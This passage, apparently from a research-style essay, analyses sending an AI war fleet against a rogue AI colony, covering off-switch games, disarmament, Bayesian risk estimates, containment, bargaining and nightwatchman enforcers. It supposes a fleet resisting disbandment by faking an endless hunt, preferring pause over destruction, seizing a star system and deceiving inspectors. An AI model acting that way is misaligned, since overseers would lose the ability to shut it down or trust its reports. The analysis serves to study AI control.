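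A fleet that has studied its orders through 20 years of war may become even less deferential, because it may have little uncertainty left about what humans want. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to allow shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

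These models assume that the AI and the human share a goal and that asking has no downside. A fleet with a slightly wrong idea of home's goal could be as confident as a loyal fleet that was right about the battle, and both would ignore a recall for what they considered home's good. Home could not tell the two apart for decades, if ever. Home might therefore do better to build a fleet that obeys a genuine recall even when the fleet is sure that home is mistaken. Such a fleet would sometimes abandon a war it was about to win, but home would not have to trust it to judge when to disobey.

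### After victory

After winning, the fleet would have a star system, an industry, weapons and no rival within light-years, much like the rogue colony it had replaced.

In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, a species called the Builders makes self-replicating war machines to exterminate a rival, the Red Race. The machines succeed and then exterminate the Builders too, because the Builders either left out a safeguard or lost it through a malfunction. The machines then cross the galaxy destroying all life. In a later story, humans repair an old Red Race weapon whose name seems to mean "anti-Berserker berserker", a description that would also fit home's fleet. The stories are not evidence, but the failure in them is plausible because the machines could go on killing after the war without developing goals of their own.

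If the fleet prefers to keep existing, an order to disband after victory gives it a reason not to win. It could leave one enemy replicator alive and pretend to hunt for it indefinitely. Those at home would have little basis for objecting, because a real hunt for a hidden survivor might look the same.

**Self-destruction** is the most convincing proof of loyalty, because a fleet that wanted the system for itself would be unlikely to destroy itself. Home would see the factories go dark 10 years after it happened. But a fleet that was only hiding would go dark too, and one working replicator could rebuild the rest. Self-destruction also leaves nobody on guard if part of the rogue AI has survived, so a fleet that cares about its mission has a reason to delay.

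A fleet may also accept a pause more readily than its own destruction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot that can choose which buttons to leave working for its human. Under some conditions, the robot leaves the pause button working but not the one that destroys it. Home could try to avoid this resistance by making shutdown the fleet's goal, as *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes for AI in general. But a fleet with that goal might shut itself down at once, which would be safe in a laboratory but useless in a war. If home locked the off switch until victory, the fleet would have a reason to declare victory too early or to let the enemy destroy it.

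**Handing over to settlers** would put people in charge at the colony, but only after a long delay. If the fleet won in year 30, the news would reach home in year 40, and settlers who then left at half the speed of light would arrive in year 60. They could leave earlier, but without knowing who had won.

When the settlers landed, they would depend on the fleet for power and protection, so the fleet could hand over formal authority and keep real control. The transfer would be more credible if the settlers brought their own industry and the keys to the fleet's weapons. But if the fleet obeyed them completely, the settlers would become the strongest power in the region, and home would have to worry about their ambitions instead of the fleet's.

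**Staying as a garrison** is the easiest promise for the fleet to keep, so keeping it would be the weakest evidence of loyalty. A loyal garrison and a fleet that had seized the system for itself would both keep their weapons, turn away strangers and report that all was well. The garrison's goals would also have centuries to change. It would be similar to the permanent enforcers that Forethought proposes, but with weapons designed for conquest.

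Home should probably order the fleet to disarm in stages. The fleet would first stop its machines from copying themselves, then dismantle its heavy weapons, and finally shut down its commanders, leaving a few simple sentinels to watch for survivors. Unarmed inspectors, built separately and sent with the fleet, would report on each stage. A disloyal fleet could deceive or destroy the inspectors, and home could not force it to continue disarming. But home could keep the settlers back until it had seen the weapons dismantled, so that a fleet that kept its weapons would have no settlers to take hostage.

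## Choosing between a fleet, containment and prevention

Home has to decide whether to launch the fleet before it can know whether the fleet will ever disarm. Let s be the chance that the fleet removes the rogue colony, and H the harm that this would prevent. Let r be the chance that the fleet goes rogue, D the harm it would then do, and C the cost of the campaign, including any innocent lives it takes. Home should send the fleet only if

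s × H > r × D + C

People at home would have to guess all five numbers. H covers only the harm that a victory would stop, and they could easily set it too high by counting all the harm the colony might do. A colony that has already sent probes to a dozen stars will do much of its harm whether or not the fleet destroys it. H is also smaller if people at home have another way to hold the colony back. If defences at nearby stars would prevent 90% of the harm, a victory would prevent only the remaining 10%.

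### When the two harms are similar

The colony and a rogue fleet would both be hostile AIs in control of a star system, so a reasonable first guess is that D equals H. Dividing the rule by H then gives

s > r + C/H

If the campaign costs little compared with the harm at stake, the fleet is worth sending as long as it is more likely to win than to go rogue. It could also do both, by destroying the colony and then keeping the system. The harm it caused would then cancel out the harm it prevented, and home would have paid for a war that replaced one rogue AI with another.

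A rogue fleet could well do more harm than the colony, since it would know home's codes and defences, and home would have designed it for conquest. If it would do five times as much harm, its chance of winning has to be more than five times its chance of going rogue. A fleet with an 11% chance of going rogue would need better than a 55% chance of winning, and one with a 20% chance would not be worth sending even if it were certain to win. Rogue kill vehicles would do little harm, so home could tolerate a much higher chance of their going rogue.

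### The rogue colony as evidence

The colony's rebellion is home's reason for sending a fleet, but it is also evidence about whether home can build a loyal one.

Suppose home gave the colony's AI its goals using the same alignment method it would use for the fleet. Before the rebellion, home thought there was a 20% chance that the method was unsound. An AI sent to another star has a 50% chance of going rogue if the method is unsound and a 1% chance if it is sound. The overall risk for any one AI was therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%.

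Among 1,000 civilisations in that position, each with one colony, 200 would have an unsound method and 100 of their colonies would go rogue. The other 800 would have a sound method, and eight of their colonies would go rogue. Of the 108 civilisations with a rogue colony, 100 have an unsound method, so home should now put the chance that its method is unsound at about 93%. The risk that a fleet built the same way goes rogue rises to 0.926 × 0.5 + 0.074 × 0.01, or about 46%.

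If the harms are equal and the cost is small, a fleet with a 40% chance of winning seems worth sending when planners use the old 11% estimate of the risk that it goes rogue, but not once they revise that estimate to account for the rebellion.

Other histories would lead to quite different answers.

| What home has seen | Chance that the method is unsound | Chance that the fleet goes rogue |
|---|---|---|
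| No colonies yet | 20% | 11% |
| One colony, which went rogue | 93% | 46% |
| Ten colonies, one of which went rogue | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| One colony, which went rogue, if even a sound method fails 25% of the time | 33% | 33% |

Nine loyal colonies are strong evidence for the method, because an unsound method would probably have lost about five of the ten. But people at home have to be sure that the nine are loyal, and from light-years away a colony biding its time looks the same as a loyal one. In the last row, the rebellion changes the risk little, because even a sound method often fails and the risk was already 30% before the rebellion.

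The update is also much weaker if the rogue AI predates the method, perhaps because home developed the method in response to the rebellion. The rebellion then mainly shows that the older method was unsound. The two methods could still share a flaw, for instance if engineers trained both AIs on similar records. If home gives that a 10% chance, and otherwise treats the old failure as irrelevant, the fleet's risk is 0.1 × 46.4% + 0.9 × 10.8%, or about 14%. The rebellion would also be weaker evidence against the method if sabotage contributed to it, though the same saboteurs might tamper with the fleet.

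Home might instead find and repair the flaw. To bring the risk from 46% back down to 11%, the repair would have to prevent about three-quarters of failures. Home would also have to confirm this with tests that a disloyal fleet may be able to pass.

### Leaving the colony alone

If the home civilization does nothing, it runs no risk of creating a rogue fleet. Whether doing nothing is safe enough depends on whether distance makes neighbours more or less dangerous.

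*Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) concludes that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. Torres starts from the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no government over them fight for gain, safety and reputation. Torres thinks no government could span the stars. He expects settlers to evolve into species with different emotions, messages to be too slow for shared institutions, and future weapons to be too destructive for deterrence to be reliable. On Earth, democracies and trading partners seldom fight each other, but distant colonies might be neither democracies nor trading partners.

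*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post, examines this argument premise by premise and concludes that it shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. The post argues that distance instead makes war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over, and few people would care what neighbours 200 light-years away were doing. It adds that people who treat remote possibilities as urgent threats are the most likely to strike first. A home that launched a fleet on thin evidence would fit this description.

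The point about isolation is convincing for a colony that wants only its own star system, but less so for an AI whose goals have no natural limit, such as making as many of some object as possible, because every other star is raw material for it. Ćirković similarly argues that in a contest between an AI that maximises paperclips and one that maximises spaceships, the second would win easily and spread its values further. Home should therefore pay most attention to whether the colony is launching anything. If it has launched nothing for centuries, H may be small enough to leave it alone, unless minds inside the colony are suffering.

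### Containing it

Home could let the rogue AI keep its star system and put defences around the others. Home would then have the defender's advantage, where there is one.

The defences would have to be in place early. Suppose home, the colony and a third star are each 10 light-years apart. If the colony sends a probe to the third star at half the speed of light, the probe arrives in year 20. Home sees the launch in year 10, so a guard would have to travel at the speed of light to get there in time. Home therefore can't wait to see where the colony is heading, and must garrison every star it wants to protect. Doubling the radius of the protected region multiplies the number of stars in it by about eight.

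Each garrison is another distant AI that could go rogue. If home sent 100 guards and each had an independent 1% chance of going rogue, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But a guard that only shoots at incoming objects needs much less judgement than an invasion fleet, and if it also can't copy itself or leave its star, it can do much less harm. By the decision rule, many guards with a small D could be better than a single fleet with a large D. That advantage would shrink over the centuries if the guards had to grow and learn to match an improving enemy.

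Guns would not stop a rogue AI from broadcasting a program and waiting for somebody to run it. Ćirković expects dangerous ideas to spread between stars more easily by radio, or as self-reproducing software, than by armed expedition. Containment therefore also means persuading every settlement not to run code from the colony.

Containment does not help minds that the colony is tormenting, or protect against a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. The usual example is vacuum decay, in which a patch of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying all matter it reaches. Nobody knows whether this is physically possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. Sending a fleet might be even worse than containment in this respect, since a rogue AI losing a war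 would have less reason to hold back from triggering it.

### Bargaining with it

Home and the colony could agree, for example, that the colony launches no probes while home radios it a steady supply of scientific results. Such a deal would be hard to check and enforce. Forethought imagines two traders in different galaxies, one of whom promises to run simulated copies of the other. From outside, a computer running the copies would probably look much like one running something else. Even if the other trader could detect cheating, the evidence would take two million years to arrive, and the cheat would have benefited all that time.

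A deal over 10 light-years is easier to enforce. If the colony breaks it in year 0, home sees the breach in year 10 and stops transmitting, and the transmissions dry up at the colony in year 20. Suppose that a year of cheating is worth k times as much to the colony as a year of honest trade, that it gets nothing once home cuts it off, and that it values each year at a fraction f of the year before. With a round-trip delay of L years, the colony does better to keep the bargain if

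k < 1 / (1 − f^L)

At f = 0.99 and L = 20, the limit is about 5.5, so the colony stays honest unless it gains more than 5.5 times as much by cheating. With the same f, a colony 1,000 light-years away, where L is 2,000, gains by cheating whenever k is even slightly above 1. But a very patient AI, with f = 0.9999, would have a limit of about 5.5 even at that distance, so patience would make an AI a better trading partner, although it also makes the AI hard to shut down.

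This calculation assumes that home can see the breach. Home might see a large launch from 10 light-years away but would not see cruelty inside a computer, so it should bargain over launches and not count on promises about what the colony computes. The colony would have doubts about home too, because home could secretly build a fleet while the bargain was running, and the colony would not see it leave until 10 years after the launch.

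### Whether more colonies mean more safety

These options all respond to a colony that has already gone rogue. Home would do better to avoid creating one, most simply by founding fewer colonies.

Jordan Stone, whose list of galaxy-wide catastrophes Forethought draws on, argued in 2025 that settling the galaxy makes such a catastrophe almost inevitable. Examples include vacuum decay, hostile self-replicating machines and a malign superintelligence. Stone's reasoning is that even if each star system had only a tiny chance of starting one, at least one of billions of independent systems almost certainly would over a very long time. The argument works only if at least one of these catastrophes is physically possible and unstoppable. In 2026 Stone said that his estimate of the chance of that varied from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

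The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a model in which settlement first lowers the risk and then raises it. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself, and survivors elsewhere can resettle it. Each planet also has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying everybody. For a small number of planets, n, the chance of losing everything in a century is roughly

0.1^n + n × 0.000001

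| Settled planets | Chance of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

In Ord's model, the risk is lowest at six planets, and beyond that another planet adds more danger than security. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily and calls the model overly simple, but the same pattern appears whenever some risks are local and others are shared. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) points out that distance usually makes colonies safer from each other's disasters, and names misaligned AI as a plausible exception. In Ord's terms, a war fleet is like an extra planet that adds to the shared risk without giving anyone a refuge.

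The AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Lukas Finnveden were less worried than Stone. Shlegeris expects people to find a way to enforce laws across space, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers. Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy hostile replicators before they became too strong. He also expects settlement to be slow enough for very capable AIs to arrive first and work out solutions, provided that people have solved alignment, which a civilisation with a rogue AI colony has strong reason to doubt.

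The political scientist Daniel Deudney would stop expansion much earlier. According to The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* concludes that people should not settle space at all, or should at least wait several centuries. Gottlieb lists six dangers Deudney sees in expansion, including new kinds of war, easier totalitarian rule, and settlers who diverge until they are alien to one another. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* reports that the gravest danger in the book, perhaps graver even than nuclear weapons, is the power to steer asteroids. Deudney considers other stars out of reach, so his argument is about the solar system. It still applies to the fleet, because home would have to build and test the fleet there, and whoever controlled the shipyards would have weapons that could destroy a planet.

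Ćirković replies to Torres that diversity is not the danger. Minds on Earth will diverge too once people can redesign themselves, so an argument for stopping settlement would also justify suppressing differences at home. Ćirković adds that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity, and expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to lose much of their inherited aggression. That is a fair reply to a forecast of endless tribal war, but a rogue AI without inherited aggression would still be dangerous if its goals conflicted with Earth's.

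### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought proposed a way to settle the galaxy without letting each colony do whatever it likes. The proposal's name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. The space supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, mentions the idea briefly, suggesting that every colonising probe might carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who earlier sketched a system of powerful enforcers with tightly restricted behaviour.

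The enforcer has to travel with the colonists because help from elsewhere would come too late. Gottlieb reports that the researcher Kevin Kohler studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and put the practical limit on a government's reach at about three months for a message and six months for an army. Even to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, a message would take 17 times the limit for messages. These figures also count against Ćirković's comparison of interstellar delays, which would last years or decades, to the delays in ancient empires.

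Under Forethought's plan, no probe could leave the solar system without a nightwatchman, and people at home might delay the first launches until they had agreed on its rules. On arrival, it would keep itself stronger than anyone else in the system by watching heavy industry and vetting any new superintelligence. It would block probes that did not carry a copy of it. It would also enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, don't risk destroying the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves. They could ask it to enforce contracts with other stars, which would solve much of the bargaining problem, and it might also collect taxes for shared projects.

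Legitimate authorities could send it new rules, for instance after a vote or after somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. The rules would take as long to arrive as any other message, and as the universe expands, the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving them.

Forethought wants a fleet reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. With nightwatchmen at 100 billion stars, a one-in-100-billion chance of each ever failing would still give one expected failure, so the chance would have to be far lower. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything so reliable today, and hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will make it possible.

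The essay acknowledges that a bad code could last forever, stifling moral progress if it was too broad and leaving loopholes if it was too narrow. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to one example, the future the supplement describes, in which the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. An enforcer of property rights would protect that distribution.

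Identical nightwatchmen, like identical warships, could all share one bug. Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, and some people would find life under it less worth living. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but that would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering.

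Stone raised a more basic worry in 2026, that any galactic enforcer might drift, become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. Stone's alternatives are for home to cap the resources each colony controls, or to send out machines that only harvest energy and have no independent rulers. A cap would still need an enforcer. The harvesting machines would avoid that problem only if they stayed simple, and then few people would ever live around other stars.

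Forethought's support is conditional, and it "would probably oppose" the proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. In a comment on Forethought's essay, a reader suggests gathering evidence before anyone leaves the solar system by increasing people's resources there tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong at each step.

The nightwatchman therefore depends on trust in a distant AI just as the fleet does, and a rogue colony built by the same method would be evidence against both. The nightwatchman's great advantage is that it is there from the start, so it could stop a rival at its first machine, while a fleet would arrive after years of industrial growth. It would not learn bad lessons from a war or face an entrenched enemy that had decades to prepare its lies. Its code is also narrower than an order to defeat another superintelligence.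 However, home would send nightwatchmen to every star rather than just one, so a shared flaw would do far more damage than it would in a fleet.

None of this helps with a colony that has already gone rogue. Forethought warns that rogue systems might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent too late, and one that had to fight its way in would need the weapons and discretion of a fleet. Home could still put nightwatchmen on its probes to empty stars nearby, where they could keep out the rogue AI's probes and keep the new settlers in check.
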